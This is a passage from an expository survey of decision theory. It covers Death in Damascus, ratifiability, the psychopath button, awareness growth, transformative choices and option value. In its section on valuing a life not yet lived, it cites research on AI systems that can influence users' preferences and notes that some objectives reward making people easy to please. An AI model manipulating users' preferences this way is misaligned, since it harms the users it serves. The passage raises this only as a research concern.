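where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after learning that she will do A. A ratifiable act is a stable point in which the thing that adjusts is the agent's own belief.

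Jeffrey wanted this test to make his theory recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it does, because someone who has decided to take one box can see that taking both would be worth $1,000 more. In the Damascus case, the test rules out both options. If the traveller has decided to stay, staying is worth 1 and going is worth 9, and the values are reversed if she has decided to go. Subtracting 1 for the journey doesn't help, since going is still worth 8 to someone who has decided to stay.

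She would have a ratifiable option if she could toss a coin whose result Death can't foresee. But Armendt (2019) warns in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that adding an option to a problem is not the same as solving it. The story can also exclude the coin, for instance by having Death hunt down anyone who uses one.

Skyrms proves that an agent who knows she will maximise expected utility, and knows how she would break a tie, must expect to perform a ratifiable act. The traveller can't know this much about herself. If she knew that she would go to Aleppo, she would be 90% sure that Death was there, and going would not maximise her expected utility. Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium also uses the concept of ratifiability.

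Ratifiability can also be a bad guide when some act is ratifiable. In an example by Anil Gupta, a person can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to smoke cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, people inclined to smoke cigarettes would do slightly better with cigars, and both would do far worse not smoking. People inclined not to smoke are best off not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable act, but it would be a terrible choice for someone almost certain that she is inclined to smoke. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, uses the case to argue that ratifiability counts for nothing beyond what an act's expected utility already includes.

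### Deliberating until the options tie

Skyrms models deliberation as a process in time. The agent works out the expected utility of each act from her present credences. She then becomes more confident that she will perform the acts that look better than average, revises her beliefs about the world to match, and works out the expected utilities again. One rule of this kind, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0, is

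new credence in A = old credence in A × U(A) / U(status quo)

where the status quo is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by her credences that she will perform them.

Suppose the traveller begins with a 20% credence that she will go. Staying is worth 2.6 and going 7.4, so the status quo is worth 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 7.4 = 3.56. Her credence rises to 0.2 × 7.4/3.56, or about 0.42. In the next two rounds it rises to 0.48 and then to almost 0.50. At 0.50 the cities tie, and she has no reason to revise it further. If she instead became certain each time that she would do whatever looked best, her credence would swing between 0 and 1 forever. Armendt explains that a process with separate steps may oscillate like this, but that shrinking the adjustments over time can guarantee that it settles.

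Joyce compares choosing without going through all this to betting at blackjack after seeing only one of your two cards, when you could look at the other for free. A player can calculate the odds without looking, but it would be silly to bet on them. Under Joyce's principle of *Full Information*, an agent should act on her expected utilities only if they reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. The fact that going currently looks better is such evidence, because it makes the traveller more likely to go and Death more likely to be in Aleppo. She has taken all of this evidence into account only when she reaches the balance point, or *equilibrium*.

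Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and he adds to causal decision theory the requirement that her credences be in equilibrium when she decides. He treats acting from those credences as performing a *mixed act*, which for the traveller would be an even mixture of staying and going. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this proposal relies on miscalculated expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

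Joyce sees no need for an extra rule against regret. At x = 0.5, the traveller values staying at 5, the average of 1 (the value she would give it if she had decided to stay) and 9 (the value if she had decided to go), so her possible regret is already included. Since both cities are worth 5, she may choose either, even though she knows she will wish she had chosen the other. If the journey reduces the value of going by 1, both options are worth 4.5 at equilibrium, and she may again choose either.

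Armendt thinks an agent doesn't have to reach equilibrium before acting, because the causal formula correctly ranks her options given whatever beliefs she has at that moment. On his view, a traveller whose camel is leaving now, and who has a 20% credence that she will be on it, should go, because going is worth 7.4 to her and staying 2.6. With more time she might come to value the two options equally, but deliberation takes time and effort, and the equilibrium can be hard to find when there are many options or the payoffs are uneven. Armendt advises anyone who recognises this kind of problem just to pick an option. Skyrms also allows an agent who sees that nothing is ratifiable to take whatever currently has the highest expected utility.

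These views differ more in what they count as a mistake than in practice. Armendt's is the most usable, but it makes the right choice depend on when the traveller stops thinking. Joyce can explain why stopping early is a fault when thinking takes no time or effort, but agrees that it needn't be one when thinking takes a lot of either.

### Paying for a useless journey

Evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula, avoids instability because the traveller's leanings don't affect the calculation. It values staying by her chance of survival *given* that she stays, and going by her chance given that she goes. Both chances are 10%, so both options are worth 1. If the journey reduces her utility by 1, going is worth 0 and she should stay.

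This seems right, and causal theory's permission to travel looks like a defect. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a version in which fleeing costs $1,000 and Death always predicts correctly. They think the agent should obviously stay and keep the money, and that the causal agent goes wrong by reasoning as though Death could predict all his behaviour except this last decision. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares argue that unstable problems test the theories better than Newcomb's problem does because people agree more about the answers. They conclude that evidential theory, unlike causal theory, gets these problems right, though they reject it on other grounds.

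A causal theorist can reply that these critics again confuse what an act causes with what it is evidence for. At the equilibrium of 0.4375, the traveller thinks Death slightly more likely to be in Damascus, by 0.55 to 0.45, and that difference exactly offsets the cost of the journey. But the reply has less force here than in Newcomb's problem, where the causal theorist has a dominance argument as well as a formula. No dominance argument is available here, because which city is better depends on the entry in the book, so the reply rests on the formula alone.

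The difficulty grows if the traveller can pay a small fee, say 0.5, to let a coin decide where she goes, and Death can't predict how it will land. Arif Ahmed gave this example in 2014, and Wolfgang Schwarz discusses it in *Dicing with death*. The coin raises her chance of survival from 10% to 50%, so Jeffrey's formula values it at 4.5 and either city at 1. The causal formula also values the coin at 4.5, but its values for staying and going always add up to 10, so one of them is always worth at least 5. A traveller who follows the causal formula therefore never pays for the coin. She turns down what she knows is her best chance of survival because, at each moment, she thinks she could get at least as good a chance for free.

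*Death in Damascus*, a LessWrong wiki entry, shows how this overconfidence can lose an agent money. As she chooses a city, she can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives, but Death always predicts her choice correctly. With even credences about where Death will be, she values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. Once she has chosen a city, she knows the ticket is worthless and sells it back for a cent. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because her credences are still even at equilibrium. If she had to decide about the ticket first, she would avoid the loss, because she already knows she will die wherever she goes. She therefore loses money only when she chooses the ticket and the city together, but causal theorists still have to explain why that should matter.

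### The psychopath button

The best-known objection to the causal rule comes from a 2007 paper by Andy Egan. In one of its examples, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live among them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

To put numbers on this, let Paul think there is a 98% chance that he is a psychopath if he presses and a 2% chance if he doesn't. Pressing is worth 10 if he isn't one and −90 if he is, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. If y is his credence that he will press, then

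EU(press) = 10 − 100(0.02 + 0.96y) = 8 − 96y

Paul begins with y close to 0, so pressing is worth nearly 8 and appears to be the right choice under the causal rule. But if he presses, he will almost certainly die. Egan argues that it is irrational to choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and that a theory that endorses such a choice is false. Jeffrey's formula, by contrast, gives pressing a value of −88.

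Armendt and Joyce both reply to a companion case of Egan's, in which a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion that makes people likely both to shoot and to miss. Their replies also apply to the button case. Armendt argues that Egan takes advice that was right for Paul's initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Once Paul expects to press, he should refrain under the causal rule. In Armendt's view, the intuition against pressing comes from taking one step of deliberation and then stopping for no reason. If Paul becomes confident that he will refrain, he should think himself sane, and would then do better to press.

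Joyce denies that the rule ever advised Paul to act on his initial beliefs, because those beliefs leave out the evidence that his own leaning provides. Deliberation takes Paul to y = 1/12. He then thinks he has a 10% chance of being a psychopath, both options are worth 0, and he may do either. Joyce accepts this kind of result however strong the correlation is. In the assassin case, even if nearly everyone who shoots misses, nearly everyone who holds back would have hit. He also distrusts the intuition in favour of holding back, because people tend to overvalue the status quo. Some readers feel less comfortable about holding back if the target will murder ten people unless someone shoots him.

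The replies show that the causal rule, properly applied, doesn't require Paul to press, but they are less convincing as a defence of allowing him to. The defence is stronger if Paul breaks the tie with a coin, because how the coin lands is no evidence about his character, and pressing then carries only the 10% risk he has already counted. If he breaks the tie by feeling an urge to press, the urge is evidence that he will die, and he should stop if he still can.

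Other philosophers have given up the rule or changed it. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's cases as counterexamples and proposes a new theory that stays as close as possible to causal decision theory. Schwarz mentions the idea that decision theory should sometimes recommend a state of indecision instead of an act. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), however, defends the original theory against the button case.

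A newer example, from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, adds a safe option. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between two boxes, A and B. If he predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other. The agent can also take an envelope containing $40, and if he predicted that choice, he put $50 in each box. Since the boxes hold $100 between them, one of them always has an expected value of at least $50, so an agent who follows the causal rule never takes the envelope, even though people who take a box usually find it empty.

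In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) suggests that ordinary caution explains the envelope's appeal. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an option is worth its worst outcome plus each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the chance, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%. With a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box, either box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, which is less than 40. A causal theorist can therefore adopt this theory and take the envelope, or dismiss the preference for the envelope as irrational risk aversion.

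Caution doesn't remove the instability, however. Suppose the Frustrater never errs and the agent thinks herself equally likely to take either box. As she becomes more confident that she will take the envelope, she also becomes more confident that each box contains $50. By the same formula, the boxes are as good as the envelope when her credence that she will take it is about 0.77, and better when it is higher. Solomon also accepts that risk aversion can't explain every case of this kind, including one by Ahmed. Risk aversion doesn't help with the coin in Damascus either, since at x = 0.5 the coin offers the same chance of survival as either city but carries a fee.

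### Can she predict her own choice?

All these calculations use the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo, but some philosophers deny that she can have such a credence while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn took a similar position in 1977, and *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott 2017) lists Itzhak Gilboa, Huw Price and Ahmed among others who have defended it. Some of them think Savage's theory has an advantage because it gives acts no probabilities.

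One reason for doubt is that measuring the traveller's credence by the bets she accepts would change her problem, as it did the fugitive's, because a bet on Aleppo would give her a new reason to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. The liquid still had a temperature before it was measured, which suggests that the traveller can have a credence even if bets can't measure it accurately.

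Joyce argues in his defence that the causal formula needs probabilities only for the states, so a causal theorist could do without probabilities for acts. But an agent may have them anyway, and she need not base them only on her past behaviour. If she regards herself as free, her decision to go is good evidence that she will go, whatever her record suggests. Elliott goes further and calls the crowding-out thesis implausible and insufficiently motivated. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, adds that it is hard to model how beliefs change during deliberation unless we treat acts as propositions, as Jeffrey does.

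Denying these credences also has awkward consequences for the traveller. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that Death is in Aleppo, and accepts that he will be in her city with probability 0.9 wherever she goes. If x is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, then 0.1 + 0.8x = 0.3, so x must be 0.25. To avoid having a credence about her own choice, she must give up one of the other two. If she gives up the one about where Death is, she can't calculate an expected utility for either city. If she gives up the one about his accuracy instead, staying is worth 3 and going 7, and she can set out for Aleppo without wavering. But on the road she is no longer deliberating, so she can predict where she will be tomorrow. If she then remembers how often the book is right, she will want to turn back.

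## How can one choose when outcomes cannot be listed or valued beforehand?

The traveller in Damascus didn't know where Death would be, but she knew that she would either live or die and what each was worth to her. A chemist trying to make a strong glue may know less. She gives herself a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of making nothing useful. She then makes a weak glue that peels off cleanly and sticks again. She had never considered that such a glue was possible, or that anyone would want one.

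This differs from not knowing a probability. Someone who doesn't know how many balls in an urn are red can still decline to bet on red, or pay to look inside. The chemist couldn't do anything similar about the peelable glue because she hadn't thought of it.

Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but didn't imagine that one could spread the other. Syphilis, by contrast, was a new outcome for Europeans after Columbus's voyages. Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities on new evidence, doesn't help in either case, because it can't raise a probability that starts at zero or assign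 one to an outcome that isn't on the list.

### Small worlds

Savage thought that an agent could turn doubts about outcomes into doubts about states. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he gives the example of a man finishing an omelette who may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil it. The man can then use four states instead of two, combining whether the egg is good or rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. He can treat any other question the same way, provided it has occurred to him.

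Savage also saw that nobody could take this method very far. He summed up the method in the proverb "Look before you leap", meaning that one should think through every contingency and choose a single plan that covers them all. At the extreme, a person would have to settle every detail of the rest of her life today. He called this "utterly ridiculous", because no human being could come close to doing it, and we cannot plan even a picnic this way. In practice, people have to isolate a *small world*, a problem simple enough to plan in this way. Savage could give no general rule for choosing one.

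In one of Savage's examples, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. How much he enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. An outcome that seems certain in a "small world", Savage's term for a simplified description of a decision, is usually a gamble when described in more detail.

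Assigning a prize a fixed value can cause mistakes even when nothing unforeseen happens, because its value may depend on the same event that determines whether it is won. Suppose a convertible is worth 20 to Jones in a fine summer and 5 in a wet one, and the two are equally likely. One raffle ticket wins the car if the summer is fine, and another wins it if the summer is wet. The first ticket is worth 10 and the second 2.5, but if Jones treats the car as a prize worth its average value of 12.5, each ticket seems to be worth 6.25.

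Savage showed that preferences in a small world can satisfy his axioms and rank such tickets correctly but still imply the wrong probabilities. Jones would seem to give a fine summer a probability of 0.8, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, although he really gives it 0.5. Savage called a small world with this defect a *pseudo-microcosm*.

The economist Ken Binmore has emphasised these limits more than Savage did. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, an agent is in a small world if she can always consider every possibility before she acts, and in a large world if she can't consider some possibilities until they arise. Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* that Savage's theory is therefore unsuitable for scientific discovery and macroeconomics. On his reading, an agent arrives at her probabilities by imagining every way events might unfold, asking what she would then believe, and adjusting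 the answers until they are consistent. The chemist hadn't imagined the peelable glue, so she hadn't finished this process, and she has no special reason to keep her probabilities of 60% and 40% when she sees it.

Binmore seems right about how much work the theory requires. But Savage applied the word "ridiculous" to planning a whole life at once, and he kept that single grand decision as the ideal behind his argument. Bradley is more moderate in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015). He thinks expected utility theory is essentially correct for an agent who is aware of all her options and the relevant possibilities, and can judge how probable and desirable they are. For anyone else, he considers it "not false, but inapplicable".

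### Choices that create their own alternatives

Some economists thought the problem was more than the effort of listing outcomes. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that "maximise profit" gives a firm no guidance when each act has a range of possible results. For example, if one product will earn 5 or 15 with equal probability, and another 9 or 10, either may earn more. The firm can prefer one range to the other, but neither is the maximum.

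Expected utility partly answers this objection because it ranks spreads of possible profits. If utility equals money, the first product has the higher expected utility, 10 against 9.5. If utility is the square root of money, which makes the firm cautious, the second product's is slightly higher, 3.08 against 3.05. Maximising expected utility therefore has a clear meaning where maximising profit doesn't, but the firm still needs to know the two spreads.

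George Shackle denied that expected-utility maximisation could handle such choices. In his view, people choose between futures they have imagined, and a choice can start something that nothing before it determined. Probabilities have to add up to one over a complete list of outcomes, but a person who can always think of another possibility never has a complete list.

James Buchanan drew a similar conclusion about opportunity cost in *Cost and Choice* (1969). He defined the cost of a choice as the chooser's own estimate, when she decides, of the enjoyment she is giving up. Nobody can check this estimate later, because she never has the experience she gave up. If the chemist turned down a teaching post to work on glue, her cost was what she expected from teaching when she declined, not the satisfaction of whoever took the post. In *The Market as a Creative Process* (1991), Buchanan and Viktor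 Vanberg added that entrepreneurs create opportunities rather than find existing ones.

The subjective part of this argument is compatible with expected utility, which already uses the agent's own values. It is more of a problem for an outsider, such as a regulator, who wants to work out the agent's costs from market prices. The creative part is harder to reconcile with expected utility. By maximising expected utility, the chemist picks the best option she has thought of, but another hour's thought might have produced a better one. She can't value that hour in the usual way, by averaging over what she might discover, unless she can already list the possible discoveries.

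Teppo Felin, Stuart Kauffman, Roger Koppl and Giuseppe Longo argued in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (2014) that nobody could list all the economic uses of things in advance, even in principle. Kauffman often gives the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Its other uses depend on people's purposes and on objects that may not exist yet, and no rule generates them all.

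It is probably impossible to list every use of a screwdriver, but a person deciding whether to buy a cheap one doesn't need a complete list. She can group the uses she hasn't thought of under "occasionally handy", because her decision will be the same whatever they are. An investor deciding whether to pay for a chemist's research is in a worse position, because most of its value may come from a use that nobody has thought of.

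### "None of the above"

An agent can do the same with outcomes in general by adding "anything I haven't thought of" to her list, which makes the list complete by definition. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) develops a formal theory of this catch-all. Each state in the theory specifies the result of every act, so with two acts and two known outcomes, adding the catch-all raises the number of states from four to nine, five of which are only partly described.

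Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle. An agent can be promised the catch-all outcome, "whatever new thing turns up", only in states where something new does turn up, because the promise is meaningless in the others. They prove that the agent's preferences among the permitted bets determine both a probability and a utility for the catch-all, provided those preferences satisfy their axioms. A high utility represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear.

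In one of their examples, a sailor can take the familiar route from Spain to India around Africa or try sailing west. Suppose that reaching India is worth 10 to him and sinking is worth 0:

| Route | Reaches India | Sinks | None of the above | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around Africa | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 |
| West | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 + 0.3x |

Here x is the utility of the catch-all, and the sailor should sail west if x is above 3⅓. But he has no obvious way to tell whether it is. Karni and Vierø would infer x from his choices, which can describe his preferences once he has made up his mind but can't help him decide. Nor can he work out x by consulting his feelings about a new continent, because he hasn't imagined one.

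Someone who cannot list the possible outcomes might use past surprises as a guide. A drug company that has run hundreds of similar projects could average the value of their unexpected results, but the first person to sail west has no such record. The theory also gives all unknown outcomes a single utility, so a surprise in the middle of the ocean counts the same as one in the sailor's home port. He could use a separate catch-all outcome for each place, but would then need a reason for each utility he assigned.

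Sometimes the exact value of x hardly matters. If the probabilities for sailing west were 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, the sailor should go unless x is below −100. The catch-all is therefore useful when surprises are unlikely and can't be extremely good or bad. When surprises are likely, or might be disastrous, the theory makes the calculation possible again, but the most important figure in it depends on the sailor's mood.

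### When a new outcome turns up

Unawareness is hard even to represent. In the standard model of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that this model conflicts with three modest conditions. The first is that if the chemist is unaware of the peelable glue, she doesn't know about it and doesn't know that she doesn't know. The second is that she can never know that she is unaware of that particular glue. The third is that if she is unaware of it, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

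To see the conflict, suppose she is unaware of the glue, and call that fact U. By the last condition she is unaware of U, so by the first she doesn't know that she doesn't know U. But by the middle condition "she doesn't know U" is true in every state, and people in the standard model know whatever is true in every state. She therefore knows that she doesn't know U, which is a contradiction. So nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

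Many later models avoid this by using a different set of states for each level of awareness. Karni and Vierø then ask how an agent should carry her probabilities over from a smaller set to a larger one. When evidence rules out some states, Bayes's rule scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø's axioms imply the reverse when new states appear: the old states give up probability in proportion, so that for any two of them, s and s′,

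P_new(s) / P_new(s′) = P_old(s) / P_old(s′)

They call this *reverse Bayesianism*. It follows mainly from the axiom that a discovery shouldn't change the agent's preference between two acts that differ only in the old states.

Suppose the chemist hears about peelable glue before she starts, and gives it a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for her two original outcomes, which she divides in the old ratio of 3 to 2:

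| | Strong glue | Nothing useful | Peelable glue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.40 | not considered |
| After | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If she values strong glue at 10, nothing useful at −10 and not trying at 0, the project's expected utility was 2. It is now 1.6 + 0.2v, where v is the value of the peelable glue, so it rises to 2.6 if v is 5. If the new possibility had been a glue that poisons its users, with a value of −30, the expected utility would have been −4.4 and she should have given up the project.

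The theory doesn't supply the chemist's 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair comparison of the two theories, but the chemist may have based her 60% on years of work and her 20% on an afternoon's thought.

If she had kept 0.2 in reserve for "none of the above" from the start, the other two figures could stay at 0.48 and 0.32. She might give 0.15 of the reserve to the peelable glue and keep 0.05 for further surprises. Karni and Vierø also allow a discovery to increase the reserve. Discovering the structure of DNA, for example, raised new questions, whereas mapping a coast leaves less of the world to explore.

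When you discover a new possibility, keeping the old ratios between your probabilities isn't always right. Anna Mahtani gives two counterexamples in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). In one, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think all such coins have a lion on the tails side, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some have Stonehenge there instead. If you give Stonehenge 0.05 and shrink the others in proportion, heads falls to 0.475. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion should fall, to 0.45.

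In the other example, you hear singing from the shower in a flat where, as far as you know, only Bob and his landlord live. You give each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer, and then realise there may be another tenant. If you give this person 0.2, it seems right to lower the others to 0.4 each. The two cases have the same structure, because in both the new possibility shares a description with an old one ("tails" or "a tenant"). Yet the probability of tails should stay the same in the coin case, while the probability that a tenant is singing should rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

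Karni and Vierø can handle the coin example by treating the discovery as splitting an old state in two. But the formal theory doesn't specify whether a discovery splits an old state or adds a new one, so someone has to decide. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction of the general principle gives the right results, and that we have to consider people's attitudes to propositions they aren't yet aware of.

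Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson attack the principle differently. In one of their cases, a person who knows only a little French and German wonders whether the film at her local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers. She becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, although nobody has told her anything new. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibilities, keeping the old ratio between her probabilities for a thriller and a comedy, and then applies Bayes's rule to what she already knew about the owner. This saves the principle, but it then applies only until she thinks about what the new possibility implies.

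More recent work loosens the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Richard Pettigrew, in *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?* (2022), finds that the usual arguments for Bayes's rule support several different rules for new possibilities, and concludes that rationality constrains us much less when we become aware of new possibilities than when we learn evidence. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), defends the catch-all, and with it the view that becoming aware of something always means splitting a possibility one already had.

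For the chemist, keeping the ratio of 3 to 2 is a reasonable default as long as the peelable glue gives her no evidence about her chances of making a strong one. If it is evidence that her ingredients can form only weak bonds, she should lower the probability of strong glue by more than keeping the ratio would require.

### Valuing a life one hasn't lived

Once the chemist has heard of the peelable glue, she can compare it with things she already values. Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's complaint that, in consumer theory, a complete record of someone's preferences among existing goods cannot be used to predict her preferences once a new good appears. In Karni and Vierø's own theory, the agent's attitude to risk and the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same when she discovers something new. But some new experiences change how a person values everything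 else.

L. A. Paul discusses choices whose outcomes can't be valued beforehand in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience may teach someone something she couldn't have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. It may also change what she cares about most. Becoming a parent can do both. Paul argues that a person who has never had a child can't know what being a parent would be like for her, so she can't assign it a utility by imagining it. She might instead choose according to whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

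Pettigrew replies that we can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown fact. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −5. Parenthood then has an expected utility of 5.5, so she should choose it over a childless life worth 4. She can base these chances on what parents report. Paul objects that this makes a very personal decision depend on statistics about other people. That may be a good reason to dislike the method, but it doesn't show that it is inconsistent. A bigger difficulty is that parenthood has changed the tastes of the people who report on it.

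The same difficulty faces the person, mentioned earlier, who is thinking of leaving the city for a village. Suppose she values each year in the city at 6 and each year in the village at 4. After two years in the village her tastes would change, and she would value a village year at 8 and a city year at 3. If she stays in the city, her tastes stay as they are. She is planning for ten years:

| Tastes used to value the ten years | Stay in the city | Move to the village | Better choice |
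|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes now | 60 | 40 | Stay |
| Her tastes in each year | 60 | 72 | Move |
| Her tastes at the end | 60 | 80 | Move |

She knows exactly what will happen and how her tastes will respond, so her response map is fixed and known. She can use expected utility to get a definite answer in each row, but not to decide which row to use.

Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues formalise such options in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by adding the person's tastes, θ, to the state of a Markov decision process. The reward for taking act a in state s is R_θ(s, a), and acts can change both s and θ. The three rows of the table correspond to three objectives, which add up the rewards using the first, current or last θ. The paper is about AI systems that can influence their users' preferences, but the woman faces the same choice of objective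 when she decides for herself.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a drawback in each. Using current or final tastes can reward making people easy to please. If a drug would make the woman value each year in a bare room at 9, both objectives would favour the drug, provided it took effect quickly enough. Using her initial tastes avoids this, but would also count against an education that left her caring about new things. Another objective uses the tastes she would have developed without interference, much as Farquhar and colleagues proposed for the news site. Those are presumably the tastes she would have if she stayed, so this objective also favours staying. A stricter objective allows a change only if her earlier and later selves would all approve. This protects her from manipulation but rules out the village, because her present self objects.

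In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew suggests averaging the values of one's different selves as a compromise. If the woman gives her later self a weight of w, moving is worth 40(1 − w) + 80w, which exceeds the 60 from staying when w is above one half. She still has to choose w and assume that her two selves measure value on the same scale. If the later self's 8 is worth only 6 on the earlier self's scale, a weight of 0.8 gives 56 for moving instead of 72, and she should stay. Her choices can't reveal the right conversion, because each self chooses only by its own tastes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, raises the further possibility that some values can't be compared on any single scale.

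George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to avoid the problem. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they recommended that economists treat tastes as stable and explain apparent changes in other ways. Someone who listens to a lot of music comes to enjoy it more because she has built up an ability to appreciate it, much as a firm builds up capital. On this view, the woman's tastes never change, but she spends two years learning to live in a village and then gets more out of it. Her ability is part of the state, like the stock of fish in the bay, and moving comes out ahead under Bellman's method, by 72 to 60.

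This is convincing for music, because a beginner usually wants to learn to enjoy it. It is less convincing if the woman cares about city politics and expects to stop caring, because she may not see her later contentment as a return on an investment. Stigler and Becker presented stable tastes as a fruitful assumption that can't be proved directly. With enough hidden abilities, a fixed utility function can fit almost any change in behaviour, so a good fit gives her little reason to accept the recommendation.

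Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a way to distinguish some of these changes. Like the fox in the fable, people may stop wanting what they can't have, without intending to or noticing. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good society if their circumstances have shaped those wants in this way. He contrasted such adaptation with learning from experience, and suggested that adaptation can be reversed but learning can't. Someone who prefers the village because she has learned what both lives are like should keep that preference wherever she lives. If she moved back to the city and came to prefer it again, her liking for the village was probably habit. This gives her a reason to trust a later self who has learned something over one who has only adapted. But she can apply the test to herself only after living in both places, so before the move she has to rely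 on what happened to people who went to the village and came back.

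## What can replace maximisation when the response is unknown?

The woman who is thinking of moving could also rent a room in the village for a year and keep her flat in the city. She would learn what village life is like and could still go back. Keeping options open is common advice for people who can't predict the results of a choice. Other rules are to limit possible regret, to find a plan that does well under many theories, or to settle for a result that is good enough. Most of these rules require less knowledge than maximising expected utility does, but keeping options open requires just as much.

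### Keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this advice for land that nobody can restore once it is built on. Suppose developing a valley now is worth 10 to its owner, while preserving it permanently is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, an average of 8. If these were her only options, she should develop. But suppose she can also wait a few years, learn which figure is right, and then either preserve the valley or develop it, which will by then be worth 9. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 16 = 12.5 on average.

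If she waited and learned nothing, she would develop for 9, so the information is worth 12.5 − 9 = 3.5 to an owner who has waited. Economists call this the *quasi-option value* of leaving the land alone for now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in studies of investment, which is the net gain from waiting, here 12.5 − 10 = 2.5.

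The owner is still maximising expected utility, but she compares plans instead of single acts. She has to know the possible outcomes, their probabilities and her chance of learning which is right. If that chance is c, waiting is worth 9 + 3.5c, which is more than 10 only if c is above 2/7. The OECD likewise treats quasi-option value as an adjustment to ordinary cost-benefit analysis when a decision involves uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

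For waiting to help, it must also bring the information. The lone seller learned how her market responds by selling, and would have learned nothing by staying at home. Keeping an option open can even do harm if other people know about it, as the government's freedom to build levees did.

Even when learning is certain, it doesn't always favour caution. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that the usual result depends on treating the first step as impossible to undo. If undoing it is merely expensive, the prospect of learning may have no effect on the first choice. Suppose an investor holds a units of an asset now and can change to b units after hearing some news, at a cost of (b − a)²/2. If the news leads her to expect a return of m per unit, she chooses b = a + m and gets

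am + m²/2

The average of m over all the news she might hear equals the return she expects today, however informative the news is. More informative news therefore raises only the second term, which doesn't depend on a. She gains from learning but has no reason to hold less of the asset while she waits. In a version of Arrow and Fisher's problem where a forest owner can cut some trees now and some later, the effect of learning depends on the third derivatives of the adjustment costs, which few forest owners could estimate.

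### Minimax regret

An agent who has no probabilities can still choose by comparing regrets. An act's *regret* in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff the act gives. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest. Lecture notes from the University of Milan credit the idea to Savage, whose own theory requires probabilities.

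Suppose the chemist can build a large plant for her peelable glue, build a small one, or make ordinary glue, which sells less well if buyers switch to a peelable one. She has no idea how buyers will respond. The payoffs below come from an example in lecture notes from the University of Auckland, with the regrets in brackets:

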